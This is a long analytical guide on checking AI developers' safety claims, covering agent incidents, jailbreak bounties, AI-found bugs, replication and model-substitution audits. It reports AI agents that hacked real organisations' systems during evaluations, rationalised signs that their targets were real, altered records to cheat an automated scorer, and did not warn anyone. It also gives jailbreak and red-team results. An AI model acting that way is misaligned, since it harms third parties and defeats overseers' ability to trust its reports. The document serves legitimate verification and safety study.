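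The outside check was still worth doing, because without it the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for nearly everything about how the agents reasoned and worked together. The outsiders showed that OpenAI's first set of transcripts held less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and supplied a much better set, and only after receiving it did the outsiders discover that agents had altered some of the records. They also published the terms they worked under and the weaknesses of their work in enough detail for readers to make the objections above.

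The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but OpenAI could not fairly cite it as evidence that the company responded well or has fixed the problem.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and published its report on 30 July.

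Others could confirm parts of Anthropic's account. The affected organisations have their own logs, although the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The operators of PyPI, the public software registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious code, could confirm that they removed it. Irregular, which had built the test environments, was also investigating, but a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the internet connection open, so it too was checking its own work. Anthropic later released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's account of that run against it.

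None of them could confirm that there were only three incidents, because that would require access to all the runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which had not yet started its investigation. The incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's search had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

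The second search was much broader, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of it. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that misses about half of all incidents could still find all four (using a one-sided 95% limit). They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag could still miss many incidents. If someone read 3,000 and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would be more than 470,000 transcripts. A better test would be for an outsider to hide realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

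METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous than the terms it had at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. This gives METR a realistic chance to find out whether Anthropic's account is right.

### Rerunning with one condition changed

In July, Anthropic said that most of the attacks happened because Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It also said that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real, and called this grounds for "cautious" optimism about more advanced models. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested both ideas by restarting the models partway through the original transcripts, usually with one detail changed.

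| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
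| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a real, established business | It acted against the target in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in about 23% of reruns, mostly just reading pages or data |
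| Internal research model | Nothing, restarting where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |

These results count against the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation. Making the evidence clearer changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. Opus 4.7's behavior seems to have depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. The internal model's decision to stop looked very encouraging in July, but it may have been mostly luck. A model with many chances to stop might still do so eventually, though Anthropic is unsure whether this one would have.

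Reruns have weaknesses. The model starts with a long record of its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage it to continue. Another model has to imitate the outside systems, and an AI grader usually judges the result. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage, and other readers have the same reasons to do so.

Repeating these experiments requires access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not use the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so they could describe the reasons its agents gave but not test whether those reasons affected what the agents did.

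### Inferring intent

Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The explanation had relied on what the models wrote about themselves, and a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or justify a choice the model has already made.

Anthropic looked for other evidence about Mythos 5. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. When Anthropic paused the run to ask about possible harm, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers if told that the answer was private, and in 13% otherwise. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic also found weak hints that the model had doubts it did not write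 down.

This is good evidence that Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was doing real damage, but not that it knew the truth and lied. Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A headline saying "Claude knew the systems were real" would be fair for Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was a real website, but too strong for Mythos 5.

The claim that OpenAI's agents deceived their testers needs the same care. The transcripts are strong evidence that some agents altered records of their actions, and that agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, because many wrote this in their reasoning. But the scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

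The evidence that agents tried to deceive people is much weaker. The clearest examples targeted Hugging Face, such as the malicious change with the harmless description. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding anything from humans, but they relied on Sol to search for it. They also found that no agent tried to warn a person about the attack, and that only three to six considered it. Failing to report misconduct is worrying, but it is not deception. A fair version of the claim would be that some agents tampered with their records to cheat an automated scorer, and that there is little evidence they tried to deceive OpenAI's staff.

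### Evaluation awareness

Even a complete and accurate transcript can be misleading if the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking for signs in the model's reasoning, such as a remark that the situation looks artificial.

Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of GPT-5.5 samples in one condition and in none in the comparison condition. The rate depends on how the test is set up, so a single figure for how often the model recognises that it is being tested means little without the conditions. Finding no signs also doesn't prove that the model was unaware, since it may recognise a test without writing that down.

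Suppose a model shows awareness of being tested in 52% of samples, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall rate would be about 6%. If people rarely give the model anything that looks like a test, its rate in real use might be closer to 10%. A report that gives only the overall rate hides this difference, so a checker should ask for separate results for the two groups. Even then, the groups may differ in other ways, for example if the more artificial scenarios were also easier.

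Anthropic's more recent results show that awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In September it reported on simulated hacking exercises modelled on that summer's incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but concluded that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only in runs where they wrote that the environment was simulated.

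The models were right that these exercises were simulations. Some of the misconduct might therefore disappear in real use, where a model has less reason to think that nothing is at stake. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, and its code ran on 15 outside systems. If a developer dismisses bad behaviour in a test because the model knew it was a test, a checker should ask for evidence that the model can tell tests from real use.

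## Checking bug bounty and red-team results

Developers' claims about security testing are either that outsiders tried and failed to break a model's safeguards, or that the company's AI finds flaws in other people's software, sometimes earning bounties for them. A failed attack is informative only if capable people tried hard, so claims about safeguards depend on the details of the test. Claims about software flaws are often easier to check, because the software's owner can confirm or deny that the flaw exists.

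### "Outsiders tried to break our safeguards and failed"

A checker should ask seven questions about a claim like this:

- **Who could take part?** Ten specialists may be a tougher test than hundreds of beginners.
- **How many hours did they spend?** Many people who sign up for a challenge barely try it.
- **How large was the prize?** Someone with a valuable jailbreak may keep it if the reward is small.
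- **What counted as success?** If one method has to answer every question, a contest can end without a winner even though people extracted a lot of harmful information.
- **Which version did they attack?** The safeguards in the test may be stricter than those on the product.
- **Who judged the entries?** The company usually does, and it has an interest in the result.
- **May participants publish?** If they may not, outsiders have only the company's account.

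Anthropic answered most of these questions for two tests in early 2025, so the tests are useful examples even though the models are now old. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first test, an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of the second, a week-long public challenge.

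| | First test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people, invited from 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Who counted as a participant | 183 people who sent at least 15 queries and hit the classifiers at least three times | 339 people who passed at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours by the 339, over seven days |
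| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced two days after the start |
| Feedback on entries | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use as they went |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

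The figures people usually quote from these tests are therefore correct. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same numbers for the public test, including $55,000 in prizes. HackerOne worked with Anthropic on the programme and links to Anthropic's post, so its account is better evidence of the payments than of the number of participants.

The first test found no universal jailbreak, but some participants did get the model to answer some of the questions. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model would give. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six of the ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about the same detail as the unrestricted model, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it in bounties.

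Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they think a novice would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. In their illustrative model, an attacker gets a detailed answer for each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This reasoning works fairly well for a novice, but it is much less reassuring about someone who already knows nine of the steps. A checker should therefore look for the partial results, which the paper includes but most summaries leave out.

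Anthropic also decided which successes to count. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to its own setup mistake, which let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the output as harmful. Excluding this report is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but it should count against a claim that nobody broke the system, since an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

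The grading was imperfect in both tests. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring entries in the first test exploited the scoring and were much less useful than their scores suggest. In the public test, Anthropic used Claude to grade the entries, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. It regraded the entries of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth, which was sensible because an error there could have changed the number of winners.

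The easiest mistake for a reader is to combine results from different versions. The version that the 183 people attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and, in tests, blocked over 95% of automated attacks. It would be wrong to write that the classifiers survived thousands of hours of human attack while barely affecting ordinary users, because those two results come from different versions.

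### What no successes among 183 people can show

Suppose that each participant has the same probability p of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they work independently. The probability that none of n people finds one is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with no successes. This is the same one-sided 95% limit used earlier for a model that fails ten times in ten attempts. For large groups, the limit is approximately 3/n, which is about 1.6% per person for 183 people.

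If the true rate were 1.6%, a group of 339 people would produce five or six successes on average. In the public test, four people passed every question and one universal jailbreak was found, both below that average. The universal jailbreak count is the fairer comparison because the first test's result was about universal jailbreaks. If 1 in 339 people could find one, a group of 183 would have about a 58% chance of finding none. The public result therefore doesn't show that the first result was wrong or that Anthropic's safeguards had become weaker.

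The two tests are not strictly comparable, however. Anthropic counted people in the first test if they had made a reasonable effort, but in the second, public test only if they had already had some success, which makes the public test's success rate look higher. Counting all 13,960 people who tried the public test lowers its rate of universal jailbreaks from about 0.3% to 0.007%. The two groups also attacked different safeguards, answered different questions and received different amounts of feedback. Anthropic thinks the automated grader made the public test easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have to try following an answer to find out whether it was right.

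Using hours avoids having to decide who counts as a participant, but hours are harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 4,720 hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that the reports may have inflated the estimate. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours. If the total was only 3,242 hours, the limit rises to about one per 1,100 hours.

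The weakest assumption in these calculations is that everyone has the same chance of finding a jailbreak. In practice, a few people probably have a good chance and most have almost none. The limit applies to people like those who entered, and is weak evidence about a specialist who stayed away. It can also seem more reassuring than it should, because one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with everyone else. At a rate of 1 in 339, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of a thousand similar attackers would find a jailbreak.

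### What expert testers have found since

Government experts have done much better than the contestants in Anthropic's first test. Xander Davies of AISI said in a talk that every system it had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). But the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI has also reported a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the two figures probably come from the same comparison, and a checker shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

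These times depend heavily on the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer could accurately call its biology safeguards strong while its other safeguards were easy to break, so a claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" should specify the subject.

OpenAI reports in GPT-5.5's system card that AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The card therefore supports the claim that AISI broke a version of the safeguards. It does not establish that the same attack worked on the released model, or that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

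In the next paragraph of the card, OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. This doesn't include AISI's jailbreak, because the campaigns were a separate exercise. Blocking a known attack shows only that the company fixed what testers had found, and new attacks might still succeed.

The difference is even clearer for GPT-5.6. Four private organisations, which OpenAI does not name in the system card, attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch, but doesn't give the number of findings. During the model's development, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these as well, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. Both accounts of the safeguards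 could be accurate, but AISI's is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the next skilled attacker will succeed.

In OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to 0% "for this attack", a result that doesn't cover other attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber material it should have flagged and 94.8% of the biological material. Reporting only the 0% would give a much better impression of the safeguards than reporting the 80.6%.

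The outside testers had advantages that real attackers lack. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately what the filters had flagged. AISI also had the exact wording of the policies. When AISI tested biosecurity safeguards in 2025, OpenAI let it switch off some protections to attack others separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses, though an ordinary attacker would probably need longer than AISI did. But ordinary attackers may have months to spend, so AISI's results are still worrying.

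Some statements about outside testing contain no result. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, the US government's testing centre CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of Anthropic's newer classifiers in the acknowledgements of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This confirms that outsiders tested the system, but a checker would still need to know which version each group attacked and what it found. Other tests have results that don't measure how well safeguards work. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 for biological risks with the content filters off and did not systematically test for jailbreaks, so its assessment can't support a claim that the filters are hard to bypass.

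A comparison with an older model can also be hard to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on external testing, but gives no figures for that testing. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This supports the comparison, but the tests were OpenAI's own and covered only the model's refusals. A checker should ask how OpenAI chose the attacks, since attacks developed against an older model may work less well on a newer one even if the newer one is no more robust overall. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could make such comparisons easier.

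### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025 and does not appear to have published results from any of them. For the first, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to whoever first found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. In August, for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added a requirement that the jailbreak not trigger moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

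If OpenAI does publish results, these changes will make the rounds difficult to compare. Getting a model to answer five questions with one jailbreak is probably easier than getting it to answer ten, but having to avoid moderation makes the task harder. The higher reward is also hard to interpret. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won, because someone had won too easily, or to attract better applicants.

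A developer that mentions a bounty in a system card tells readers it is looking for weaknesses. That is good practice, but not evidence that the safeguards are strong. The GPT-5.5 card announces the biology bounty as newly launched, so the card couldn't have included a result. The later account of GPT-5.6's safeguards doesn't include one either.

### "Our AI finds bugs and earns bounties"

Claims about AI-found bugs often start with a large number of reports. Each report is only an allegation that a flaw exists. Somebody has to decide whether the report is valid, whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and whether the flaw is serious enough to fix.

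XBOW, a start-up that builds an AI system for finding security flaws, announced in June 2025 that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The company had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and published how many had each status at the time:

| Status | What it usually means | XBOW's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The owner accepted the report and fixed the flaw | 130 |
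| Triaged | A reviewer accepted the report, but the owner has not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the same flaw | 208 |
| Informative | The report contains useful information but needs no action | 209 |
| Not applicable | The report is invalid or outside the programme's rules | 36 |
| New or pending | Nobody has made a final decision | 158 |

These figures add up to 1,044, slightly below the company's rounded total. Reviewers had accepted only 433 of the reports, or about 41%, so a headline that XBOW had found "over 1,000 vulnerabilities" would have been wrong. Owners had fixed 130, or about 12%. A fairer measure of accuracy counts only the 886 reports with a decision, of which 49% were accepted and another 23% were duplicates. Duplicates are some evidence of the system's ability because they are usually real flaws, but finding them again doesn't make anyone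 safer.

HackerOne's leaderboard ranks participants by the reputation points they earned for valid reports over a period. An automated system can test far more targets than one person can, so it can reach the top by finding many fairly ordinary flaws. XBOW's first place was therefore good evidence that its system was productive, but weaker evidence that it was better at hacking than the best people on the list.

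XBOW said that its system found the flaws automatically and that its security team reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. The share of bad reports would probably have been higher without this review. HackerOne could confirm the ranking and the status of each report. It could not see how much XBOW's staff had helped the system, for example by choosing targets or repairing failed attempts, so that part of the claim depends on XBOW's own account.

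The owner of the software can provide stronger confirmation. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, credited XBOW in a public advisory with finding a flaw in its GlobalProtect remote-access software. The flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2025-0133, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An entry is good evidence that a flaw exists, but minor flaws get numbers too. Palo Alto Networks rated this one low to medium, depending on the customer's settings. A missing number is not necessarily suspicious, because flaws in a company's own website often don't get one.

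Severity ratings need some care because the finder looks better if the flaw is critical and the owner looks better if it is minor. The checker should start with the owner's rating, then check what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. A flaw that can be exploited only after a user clicks a malicious link is usually less serious than one that can be exploited on any exposed server.

### GPT-6 Astra's zero-days

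OpenAI's September 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra are more impressive than XBOW's and harder for outsiders to check. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra found several zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers do not yet know about) in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. No bounty was involved, so no platform could confirm the reports.

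OpenAI says its experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and could use up to 64 subagents. It produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

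Without that check, OpenAI could have announced an attack on a browser that ordinary users don't have. The correction makes the rest of the account more credible, but it also means that people noticed the mistake and gave the model a new task. So it would be accurate to say that the model achieved the browser result without expert guidance on how to find or exploit the flaws, but an exaggeration to say that it did so without any human involvement.

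Irregular's outside test supports some of OpenAI's claims. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with the strongest protections, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. The two organisations may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened", but the summary in the system card isn't detailed enough to tell. A checker can reasonably say that both found that Astra can discover and exploit zero-days, but that only OpenAI claims it can do this against hardened systems.

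Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which gives the model known flaws and tests whether it can build attacks that use them. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can find new flaws. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because in one task Astra remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two zero-days.

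OpenAI has withheld the names of the products from its browser and operating-system tests because users may still be at risk. It reported the flaws it found in those tests to the maintainers, and was still disclosing the two from the benchmark. Irregular is handling disclosure of its own findings. Withholding the names is reasonable, but until the maintainers publish advisories, the public cannot confirm how many flaws were new or how serious they are.

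A developer in this position could still make its claim easier to check later by publishing a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code calculated from the full text that doesn't reveal its contents. Once a fix is available, the developer could release the report, and readers could recalculate the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. The maintainer could then confirm that the flaw was real and that nobody had reported it earlier.

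### Who can confirm each kind of claim

The company that ran the test has the best records for checking a claim that safeguards survived an attack. Participants can confirm what they tried and whether the company rejected a successful entry, but each knows only their own part. A bounty platform can usually confirm who received money. If the company gives it access, an outside team can attack the current safeguards itself, as AISI does, which is more useful than any of these checks. Members of the public can sometimes disprove the claim by finding a jailbreak, but failing to find one proves very little.

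When a company claims that its AI found a software flaw, the software's maintainers can test whether the flaw is real, and they have a reason to do so because they don't want to spend time on false reports. Once they have published a fix, other security researchers can examine it too. But neither group can see whether the AI worked alone. Only the company has the transcripts that would show this, so an evaluator would need access to them to check.

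### Confidentiality terms for bounty hunters

OpenAI's three published sets of biology bounty terms, from July and August 2025 and April 2026, all put "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants to the programme that began in July 2026 must also sign one. The quoted wording appears broad enough to stop participants from saying publicly that they succeeded or that OpenAI wrongly rejected their entry, so their silence is not evidence that they failed.

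Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak for biological weapons questions could be dangerous, and even the questions might give useful hints. This is a reason to withhold the methods and answers, but not the number of people who succeeded. After its public test, Anthropic reported how many people had passed each question, named the winners and explained why it had counted only one jailbreak as universal. OpenAI could publish similar totals for its biology bounties without revealing how anyone won.

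The best terms for checking a claim would let participants confirm that they took part, how long they spent and whether the company accepted their entry. They could also let participants publish the method after a set period, or once the company has fixed the weakness. Security researchers often disclose software flaws under similar deadlines. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because a fix may block one version of an attack but leave close variations working, so a set deadline for publishing a biological jailbreak could be risky.

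A checker who wants to quote a participant should ask which terms they signed, because the programme's agreement may prevent someone who knows a lot about how the company judged entries from answering. A critic who refused to sign may be free to speak but know little about the judging.

### Legal protection for independent testers

People who test safeguards outside an official programme take a larger risk. Trying to make a model produce forbidden material usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the company can close the tester's account and may threaten legal action. People who could disprove a claim may therefore decide not to try, which would leave the public with less evidence.

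The main proposal for dealing with this is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects testers who follow certain rules. In a 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, because someone who is safe from lawsuits still can't test a model without access to it.

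*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators and protections for whistleblowers. It argued that both could reveal more than companies disclose on their own. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, protects employees who report serious risks but does not create a safe harbour for outside testers.

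Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But this policy could change, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing. It is also unclear how far the policy covers someone who makes a chatbot give dangerous advice without breaking into any computer.

Under a safe harbour, a person seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and companies would have trouble telling the two apart from the prompts alone. Conditions could reduce this risk, such as requiring testers to register beforehand, report what they find promptly and keep dangerous answers private. Registration would exclude some people who want to remain anonymous, but that seems justified for tests involving biological and chemical weapons. There is little reason to require registration for less dangerous subjects,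 such as whether a model gives biased answers.

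## Repeating the test and confirming which model was tested

A checker who doubts a result can try to get it again. People call several different exercises "replication", and the technical terms don't help much. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "replicability" and "reproducibility" in 2020. It is clearer to say exactly what someone repeated.

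| Exercise | What it needs | What agreement shows | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring the saved outputs | The outputs, answer key and scoring rules, but no model | The evaluator applied its scoring rules correctly | A grading mistake or an unclear rule |
| Rerunning the same test | The same model version, tasks, harness and budget | The result was not a one-off | Chance, a changed model, a different set-up or an error in the original |
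| Testing the same claim by another method | The model, and new tasks or techniques | The claim does not depend on one test's design | One of the tests is poor, or the claim was too broad |

Rescoring takes the least work, so it should normally come first. If a program does the scoring, chance usually plays no part, so a different total means somebody made a mistake. But rescoring cannot show whether the outputs came from the wrong model or whether the evaluator left some out.

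Failing to reproduce a rare behaviour can be weak evidence against the original report. AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol take unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, there is about a 36% chance that another 35 runs would show no unsanctioned actions. A tester would need about 104 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again. Even 104 runs without the behaviour would not show that AISI's report was false, because the original transcript is evidence of what happened in that run.

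Capability scores have the same problem. Suppose a second evaluator repeats AISI's test on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts instead of 6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A larger gap can also have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in model and computing budget, as with the FrontierMath scores.

### Obstacles to rerunning a test

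Private tasks protect a test from contamination, but they also stop other evaluators from repeating it. A second evaluator can sometimes get the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, but a journalist or a rival developer usually can't.

Even when the tasks are public, the set-up may be hard to copy. OpenAI has scored many of its models on 477 of the 500 tasks in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. It has since averaged scores over 5 trials for some models and 25 for another. Someone who reruns the benchmark without knowing these details may be running a slightly different test.

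A checker also cannot expect a model to repeat its answers word for word. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to two open-weight models through several companies and also ran the models themselves. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token, which should remove randomness. The companies' outputs still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

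Cost is a smaller obstacle for multiple-choice questions than for agents. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token budget cost about $10 each on average. At that price, repeating 1,000 runs, the number METR normally does, would cost roughly $10,000, not including the cost of reading the transcripts.

Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before outside investigators could use it, and many early test versions are never released publicly. Evaluators should save the model's outputs, because rescoring them may be the only check left once the model is gone. If the model is still available, the checker has to confirm that it is the one originally tested.

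### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which a note described as optimised for conversation. Meta released a different version for download.

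LMArena responded within days that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also updated its policies on fair and reproducible evaluation and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

The 1417 score came from real votes, and a rerun with the experimental version would probably have given a similar score. More reruns would not have revealed the mistake, which was to treat the score as the released model's.

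*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the version of a model that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, so a developer may want to have one audited and sell the other. The paper suggests giving every version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the model works. This would be easy and would prevent accidental mix-ups, but readers would have to trust the developer to use the IDs correctly.

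### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Researchers have developed statistical tests mostly to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. An evaluator could use them to compare a released model with the one it tested, if the evaluator has the tested model's weights or saved enough of its outputs.

One method, model equality testing, needs only the text of the answers. The checker collects answers to the same prompts from the two sources being compared and measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the sources are the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. The checker then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

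Cai and colleagues found that this test is easy to defeat. They mixed a model's answers with those of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. When the copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time on quantised copies, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name also fails if the provider gives it a hidden instruction to give a different one.

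A newer test needs the weights of the claimed model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe an audit that works as follows:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the service and save the answers.
2. Run the claimed model locally to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what the model would typically write. The score is z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
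3. Adjust for honest differences in settings by choosing the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at which the scores balance out around zero.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
5. Compare the count with a threshold from 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the claimed model.

The third step matters because many tests compare a service with one reference set-up, so an honest provider that changes its settings can appear to be cheating, as *CertClaim* (2026) notes. Mei and colleagues' audit had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that usually runs these models). The audited models had 27 and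 31 billion parameters.

The audit's worst result is the most relevant to external evaluations, because a developer that swaps versions between a test and a release will usually be swapping closely related models. Mei and colleagues replaced some answers from Qwen3.8-27B with answers from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. In one set of long answers, the audit caught this at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. A developer swapping versions would be replacing every answer, though, which is easier to detect.

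Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that two versions are identical. Outsiders also can't run API-TAIL on a closed model because they don't have its weights.

### Published fingerprints of model files

If the checker has the model file, a hash like those suggested earlier for unpublished bug reports is a much simpler way to confirm which model was tested. The developer publishes the file's hash in the system card, and the evaluator calculates the hash of the file it tested. If the two match, the files are almost certainly the same, because changing even one weight would give a completely different hash.

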